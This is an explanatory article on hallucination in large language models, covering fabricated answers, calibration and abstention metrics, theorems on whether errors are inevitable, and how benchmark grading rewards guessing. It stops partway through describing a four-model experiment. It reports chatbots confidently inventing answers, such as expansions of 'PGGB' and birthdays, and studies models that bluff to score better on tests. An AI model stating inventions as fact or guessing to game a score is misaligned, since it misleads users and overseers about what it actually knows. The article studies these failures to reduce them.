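# Hallucination in large language models: whether confident fabrication can be eliminated, and whether forming theories needs invention

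## What a hallucination is and how a language model comes to produce one

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can make up a birthday, a quotation or a reference to a nonexistent article, and the invention usually reads just like a correct answer. A confident fabrication is a hallucination stated with no sign of doubt.

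In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the four letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese model DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and a diagram in the paper implies that the right answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

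### How a model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

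No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Developers can add a check, such as a web search or a program that tests the output.

The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. The output therefore becomes more varied and less predictable as the temperature rises. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least probable candidates before the draw.

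A language model can hallucinate without random sampling. If the most probable continuation is false, greedy decoding produces the same falsehood every time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put questions to models in many paraphrases and under five decoding settings, and found that sampling mostly changed the phrasing. One of Meta's open Llama models repeated its exact wording across conditions only 34% of the time, yet the researchers' classification of its answers agreed 85% of the time.

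The probabilities come from training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the model to give more probability to whichever token came next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no true-or-false labels and provides only examples of fluent language. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI compares this to an algorithm that could learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs but, however advanced, could not work out a pet's birthday from one.

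When a model has to continue the words "was born on", its prediction depends on how often the person's birth date appears in the training text. Einstein's appears many times, so the probability concentrates on the right date. If the person is obscure, the model has learned just as firmly that a date comes next, but little favours the right one. The probability spreads over many dates, and the program picks one of them. The output is a date in the usual format in both cases. A model could produce wrong dates in this way even if every sentence in the training text were true.

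Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They report this test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper that contains the PGGB case.

Next, in post-training, developers shape the pretrained model into an assistant with example conversations and rewards for good responses. At this stage, the model can learn to reply "I don't know" to a question about an obscure person's birthday. It can also learn to guess, since many tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting ignorance.

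### False compared with what?

A model's output can contradict facts about the world or a document that the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each. In one, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model's summary says revenue exceeded them. A reader can identify this error from the article alone. In another, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami. The user supplied no document in this case, and the answer is wrong because Jon Fosse won the prize.

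The two standards can conflict. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call it a hallucination and a researcher on general question-answering to disagree. They propose that whoever runs a test should name a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference. Summarisation researchers have often been stricter, counting any detail that the document does not support, even if it is true. This is why the usual definition includes "or unsupported".

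Papers often call errors that contradict the supplied text "intrinsic" and the rest "extrinsic", but usage varies. Some researchers use "extrinsic" for claims that nobody can verify from the source, and others use it for claims that are false about the world.

Fiction written on request is neither kind of error. A user who asks for a story about an imaginary country wants invention, and the story makes no claims about real geography. Kalai and colleagues make this exception explicitly in their 2025 paper. The same material becomes a hallucination when the model presents it as fact. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the supplied document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is "Freedstadt", on the eastern coast.

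Researchers also disagree about whether an error counts as a hallucination when the model expresses uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would use the word only for confident errors, as would Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. When a paper reports that a method cut hallucinations by 40%, readers may want to check whether it counted hedged errors such as "I'm not sure, but possibly 1962."

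### The word and its rival

The term "hallucination" came to language models from image processing, where it carried no criticism. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* (2023) traces it to 1970s models of neurons and then to the computer scientist Eric Mjolsness, who brought it into image processing in the 1980s. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published an algorithm for "face hallucination", which deliberately invents plausible detail to turn a blurred face into a sharp one.

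The word took on a negative meaning when people began applying it to text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy used it to describe a small language model's generation of an incorrect citation link, and by 2017 researchers on machine translation were using it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation applied it to claims that the source document did not support. When models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean factual error in general. Newspapers adopted the term after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

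Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination" because it ordinarily means a false perception, and a language model answering a written question is not perceiving anything. The leading alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for what some patients with brain damage do when they fill a gap in memory with a false account, often confidently and without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues for this term because it does not suggest that the model has sensory experiences, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and does not imply malice. The paper acknowledges that "confabulation" is still a metaphor from psychiatry. The term also compares the model's errors to failures of memory instead of perception. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use the term "hallucination", found no consistent definition and favoured "fact fabrication" as a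 description of many cases.

Most papers treat "confabulation" and "hallucination" as synonyms, but Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that persists however the question is rephrased, which suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If some rephrasing brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The term refers to a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

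### Calibration, abstention and coverage

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Abstention is declining to answer, and coverage is the share of questions that a system answers.

Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answers to five questions and gets four right, and has 40% confidence in its answers to five others and gets two right. It is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. If it answers all ten, its coverage is 100%, with six right answers and four wrong ones. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its coverage falls to 50%, with four right answers and one wrong one. Abstaining prevents three errors but also withholds two correct answers.

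Another model might have 60% confidence in every answer and get six out of ten right. It is also calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which four answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues use nearly this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination lets a model withhold wrong answers while losing fewer right ones.

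Real models show this trade-off between correct answers and errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions answered without outside sources. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score of correct minus incorrect answers is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

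### Three scores for the same answers

How good a model looks depends on what the score does with abstentions. Three measures recur in the evidence, and all three appear in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define them as follows:

- Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions.
- The net score (originally the "Omniscience Index") is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count zero.
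- The hallucination rate is incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, abstentions included.

A grader can also mark an answer as partially correct, for instance "25" when the correct answer is 24.8. Partially correct answers get no credit, but they count in all three denominators.

In the table, A is the model with 80% and 40% confidence answering every question, B is the same model abstaining when its confidence is below 50%, and C is a better-informed model that never abstains.

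| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 30 | 17% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 60 | 100% |

A beats B on accuracy but does worse on the other two measures. C beats B on accuracy and net score, yet its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave wrong answers rather than abstaining on both questions it failed to get right. The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong, which is 20% for C.

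Real models show the same difference. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but its net score (percent right minus percent wrong) is about −56, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%, followed by a far smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that abstained on every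 question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues admit, would have put it fourth of the 36 models they first tested.

### The two disputes

Much of the disagreement over whether confident fabrication can be eliminated, or only reduced, is about how many correct answers one is willing to lose. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues suspect that models cannot separate their true answers from their false ones well enough for that, so that a model could reach zero errors only by withholding many correct answers.

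The other dispute is whether eliminating hallucination would make models less inventive. "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is a new combination of familiar parts, and so are many scientific hypotheses. If the same capacity produces both, training a model not to hallucinate might make it worse at forming hypotheses. But it might not, because the model could still produce guesses and offer them as conjectures to test instead of stating them as facts.

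## The case that hallucination cannot be eliminated

Since 2023 several researchers have published proofs that language models must hallucinate under certain conditions. Researchers disagree mostly about the conditions, especially whether the model may say "I don't know".

### Every program is wrong about something

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapt diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always stops with an answer. They represent the truth as another computable function, f, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

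The proof lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and lists all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then constructs f, the function that gives the correct answers, to disagree with model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The function f is computable, because a program can run model i on question i and output something else. If f(sᵢ) is instead made to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then model k is wrong on question k and on every later one, so each model makes infinitely many errors. The argument assumes only that a model is a program, so better data, a different architecture or cleverer prompting makes no difference.

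The proof's weakness is that it starts with the models and then constructs a truth to contradict them, whereas facts about the real world do not depend on what any model answers. Applied to a pocket calculator, the theorem gives a function on which the "correct" answer to some sum differs from the calculator's, but this is no reason to distrust the calculator's answer to 3 + 8.

Xu and colleagues also give examples in which the correct answers are true in the ordinary sense. Listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n cannot finish the list once n is large. But a model could reply that the list is too long. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world". They say their general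 theorem does not apply to models that receive information about f from outside their training examples, such as from a database or a search engine.

A model can err on infinitely many questions and still err rarely. For example, a model that erred only on questions more than a million characters long would err on infinitely many of them, but no user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, as the title indicates.

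### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use a statistical argument to derive a rate of hallucination. They consider facts that follow no rule, such as what someone named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday.

Their proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet recorded. Likewise, if 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in fresh text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. A model that imitates the text well must give about that much probability to statements it was not trained on. Since the training text does not distinguish the true ones from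 the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300·|facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

MF is the share of the n training facts that appear exactly once. The third term is tiny when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can lower the rate by making the model less calibrated.

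### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues later derived this result from a more general one, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take the quiz: it marks a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above a fixed threshold. The theorem is

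err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?").
- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, E is the set of plausible texts that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The quiz threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up their probability according to the model and according to the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two totals.

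The proof in the *Nature* version treats the two ways to misjudge an item separately. In the first, the model accepts an error, which means it generates that text with probability greater than 1/|E|. The same text appears in the quiz with probability only 1/(2|E|), so these texts contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Second, the model can reject a valid text. All the training text is valid, so twice the quiz error from this source equals the total probability that the training distribution gives to texts below the threshold. The model gives those texts the same total probability to within δ. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest comes from errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

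For facts without a pattern, a judge can do no better than chance on the unseen ones, so err_iiv is large. By the theorem, the model must then make errors unless δ is also large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the total probability the model gave to the high-probability texts were too high or too low, it could improve its predictions by multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. Training that can make this adjustment tends to do so.

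The same reasoning covers errors unrelated to missing facts. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common and these are the only endings, it errs at least half the time, though a better model removes this error.

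### The singleton bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the theorem into a bound that one can calculate:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses: the right date and "I don't know". The bound assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others, and it holds with at least 99% probability.

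The answers to questions that never came up in training had no influence on the model, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. However the model judges those answers, it will get half of them wrong on average. This makes 2·err_iiv at least roughly equal to the probability of meeting an unseen fact, which the singleton rate estimates.

Suppose that sr is 20% and δ is zero. The result depends heavily on N:

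| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 242% | −222% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

With 1,000 examples the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out, since no error rate can be below zero. It becomes positive at roughly 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest. By their formula, its error rate with 100 million examples would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible at that size.

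The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. National capitals all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum hallucination rate. Models rarely get them wrong. Few references to books and articles should be singletons either, because authors and publishers mention their work in many places, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute these to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. If they are right, invented citations are not statistically unavoidable.

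### The lookup-table reply

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing an easily built machine that never hallucinates. It looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have not yet gone through post-training.

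The machine can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because its δ is large. Suppose that the training texts always state a date, and that a model memorises every birthday in the example above and says "I don't know" about everyone else. The model gives a high probability to everything it produces, but to only about 80% of fresh text from the training distribution, because the other 20% gives birthdays that weren't in its training data. So δ is about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate, and the bound no longer requires any errors.

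The memorising model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because it gives every date with full confidence and is always right. It fails to imitate text that states birthdays it has not memorised. Kalai and colleagues mean this failure when they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", and an assistant does not need to avoid it.

Some evidence suggests that post-training moves models in this direction. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They add that calibration on such an exam differs from the kind in their theorem.

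The reply refutes only the claim that every language model must hallucinate, for which one counterexample is enough. That counterexample, a lookup table, would be a poor assistant. The harder question is how much a system must leave unanswered to avoid errors.

### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this trade-off as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. One can think of the set as all the true statements. The adversary reveals the set's members one by one, and after each one the algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the set. It never sees a string labelled as false, and nobody tells it whether its outputs were right.

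Their main theorem is that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to eliminate hallucination. The result is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that an algorithm in the same position cannot, in general, work out which language the adversary chose.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the algorithm works. The algorithm keeps a sequence of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before it, and draws its output from a candidate far along the sequence. Eventually the true language enters the sequence and stays there. Every later candidate is contained in the true language, so output drawn from one of them belongs to the true language too.

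An algorithm that avoids errors this way loses breadth, because it also leaves out correct outputs. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 20, and the candidates are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four. A new multiple of four is correct in all three cases, so the algorithm will produce only those, even if the true set is the even numbers and 6 and 10 would also be correct. Later examples would resolve this with three candidates, but with infinitely many, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its output forever.

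Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss is necessary. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that it is for most collections of languages and for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. They require that, as the training set grows, the probability that the model can output anything invalid or copied goes to zero. The probability that it can output every unseen valid string must also go to one. A model that met both requirements could produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. With a model in this class, one could then identify the true language, which is impossible for most collections.

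The result depends on the model learning only from valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that both goals can be achieved for any countable collection if the model also sees strings labelled as invalid, and they suggest that post-training feedback can provide this information. Similarly, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, find that an automated hallucination detector cannot succeed in general if it learns only from correct examples, but can if experts also label incorrect ones.

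Breadth is also a demanding standard, since it requires a model to be capable of producing every valid string. An assistant can be useful while falling far short of that. The positive result is limited too, because the algorithm stops making errors at some finite point but receives no signal when it gets there.

### How much can an error-free system answer?

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it never makes an error. The system must eventually respond to every yes-or-no question with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and only a wrong "Yes" or "No" counts as a hallucination.

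The obstacle is a classical one in the theory of computation. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program can accept every member of the first and reject every member of the second, whatever it does with anything outside the two sets.

The standard example is a consistent formal theory of arithmetic that has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program can separate the set of statements that such a theory proves from the set that it refutes. If a system answered "Yes" to every statement in the first set and "No" to every statement in the second, its "Yes" answers would separate the two sets, so no such system exists, even if it is free to abstain on all other statements.

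Each question that causes trouble here has a proof or a refutation in the theory, and a program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually find it. But the search would never stop on a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes, and no program can always recognise such statements and abstain. An assistant that must reply in finite time will therefore sometimes abstain on a question that the theory settles, or else get one wrong.

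An error-free system must leave infinitely many settled questions unanswered, though the theorem does not establish what percentage. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add their answers to a table and obtain the impossible program. Any particular settled question can still be answered, because the programmer can add its answer to the table. Imamura says that the result is worst-case and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

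The obstacle does not apply to some theories. For Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, a program can settle every statement. Xu and colleagues still list it among their hallucination-prone problems, because the time needed to settle a statement grows doubly exponentially with its length. A fast system that is allowed to abstain would have to leave some long statements unanswered, but it could avoid answering them wrongly.

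Imamura's theorem is a sound but limited reply to the lookup table. It shows that abstention sometimes loses coverage that no engineering could recover. It has little bearing on questions about birthdays or court cases, where missing information limits coverage.

### An impossibility inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem in how a model combines its own parts. He pictures a model's components, such as the attention heads that pick out relevant earlier text, as bidders in an auction. Each has private knowledge and competes to influence the answer. He wants the process to have four properties:

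- Truthfulness: reporting its knowledge honestly is each component's best move, whatever the others do.
- Conservation: the charges and credits that components receive for influencing the answer sum to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

His first theorem is that no mechanism has all four when the components "contest" a fact, which roughly means that all of them hold it. The proof uses results from the economics of auctions by Theodore Groves, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. Under his assumptions, these results fix the form of the payments in any truthful and optimal mechanism, except for an amount added to each component's payment that does not depend on that component's own report. Conservation requires these amounts to add up to Ω, which represents the total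 credit due.

A case with two components shows why this can fail. Suppose both know the same fact, which adds 1 point to the answer. Leaving aside a fixed cost that cancels out, Ω is 0 if neither reveals the fact and 1 if at least one does. Each component's amount can depend only on the other's report, so the total when both reveal the fact plus the total when neither does must equal the sum of the two totals when only one does. Here that would require 1 + 0 = 1 + 1, which is false, so the payments cannot balance. If each component knew a different fact worth 1 point, the requirement would be 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, which is true, and the payments could balance.

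The assumptions are strong, and Karpowicz acknowledges this for many of them. He says that independent private knowledge is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks. If honesty only needs to be the best strategy on average, known mechanisms restore the balance. The conflict also disappears if some available response expresses all the relevant truth. The proof never uses the participation assumption.

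A more basic difficulty is that Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean confidence beyond what the model's components supplied, and he states that his theorem does not prove any output false. He also gives a version for a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which the output's confidence never matches what the components supplied. But the size of that gap depends on how one divides the model into components, and can change even when the output doesn't, so it cannot show whether a birthday is invented. Of all these results, his has the least bearing on whether an assistant can stop fabricating.

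### What this means for a deployed assistant

A deployed assistant, unlike the models in most of these theorems, has gone through post-training, can abstain, and often has a search engine and other tools.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A program that is right under every computable version of the truth | Being right about the actual world, or wrong very rarely |
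| Kalai and colleagues | A pretrained model that imitates its training text closely and makes no errors on one-off facts | Abstaining after post-training, or looking the fact up |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | For most collections, learning from valid examples alone to produce everything valid and nothing invalid | A narrower range of output, or learning from labelled errors |
| Imamura | An error-free program that always stops and answers everything a theory such as arithmetic settles | Error-free answers to a smaller set of questions |
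| Karpowicz | Balanced accounts among components that contest a fact, under strict honesty and optimality | Whether the answer is true |

Suppose a user asks such an assistant for the birthday of someone whose obituary appeared once in a local newspaper. The assistant can search for the obituary and, if the search fails, say that it does not know, so no theorem here forces it to invent a date. Errors become unavoidable only if the developer requires a date every time, and developers can in effect require this by the way they grade their models.

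Imamura's theorem still applies to a language model connected to a search engine and a proof checker, because the combination is itself a program. Kalai and Vempala also point out that a model that samples its words and gives every string some nonzero probability cannot have a hallucination rate of exactly zero, although the probability of hallucination can be small enough to ignore.

The theorems therefore rule out an assistant that answers every question and is never wrong, but not one that declines some questions and almost never states a falsehood with confidence. They do not determine how many everyday questions such an assistant would have to decline, which depends largely on how well a model can tell when it does not know.

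## The case that hallucination is a problem of incentives

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", yet post-trained models still invent birthdays and book titles. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint and 2026 *Nature* paper that this persists because most influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, reward guessing. Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student who bluffs in an exam. They describe models as "always in exam mode", whereas students also learn outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

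### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. The proof that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule takes two lines:

1. Abstaining scores 0 for certain.
2. There are finitely many plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one, so some answer has a probability p > 0 of being right, and giving it has an expected score of p.

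A blind guess at a birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero for not answering. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search fails.

The proof shows which response has the highest expected score, but not how strongly training pushes a model towards it. The reward for guessing can be small. On SimpleQA, deducting about 0.08 points per error would have cancelled o4-mini's accuracy lead over GPT-5-mini.

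### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined two leaderboards that collect existing tests, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They also examined SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These sources contain ten different tests, nine of which use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

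The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

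Ten tests are a small sample, but Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. They do not deny that some tests reward abstention. HELM's full collection includes one in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, and the right answer when asked who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. That test is not on the leaderboard HELM lists first.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), is a similar case. It marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Wei and colleagues wrote that an ideal model would not attempt questions on which it lacks confidence. But developers often quote only the accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

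### The confidence threshold

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that an error costs L points, an abstention scores 0, and a model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is this threshold, L = t/(1 − t). A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points per error. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

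If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score under binary grading is 0.6 points for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score for answering falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

The tester can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If t is 0.75, the model would earn 0.6 points on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because they think it is easier to understand.

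Neither scheme is new. India's entrance exam for engineering colleges deducts marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. A tester might append, "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident, since an error loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and 'I don't know' earns 0." A tester who wants plain accuracy would tell the model to make its best guess even if unsure.

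If a test doesn't state the penalty for errors, a model has to use the same level of caution as on every other test. More cautious models then score better as the penalty grows, so no single model is best on every test unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when the penalty is small enough and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

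When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gave nearly ten extra wrong answers for every extra correct one, which suggests that most of its earlier abstentions were sensible.

They also want testers to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already use. One more hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of other tests reward guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes how to add these rubrics to three existing tests, covering school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. One version of the mathematics test deducts 100 points per error, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%.

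### The experiment on four models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 where the article names GPT-5.)

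As a safeguard, a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the user gets "I don't know".

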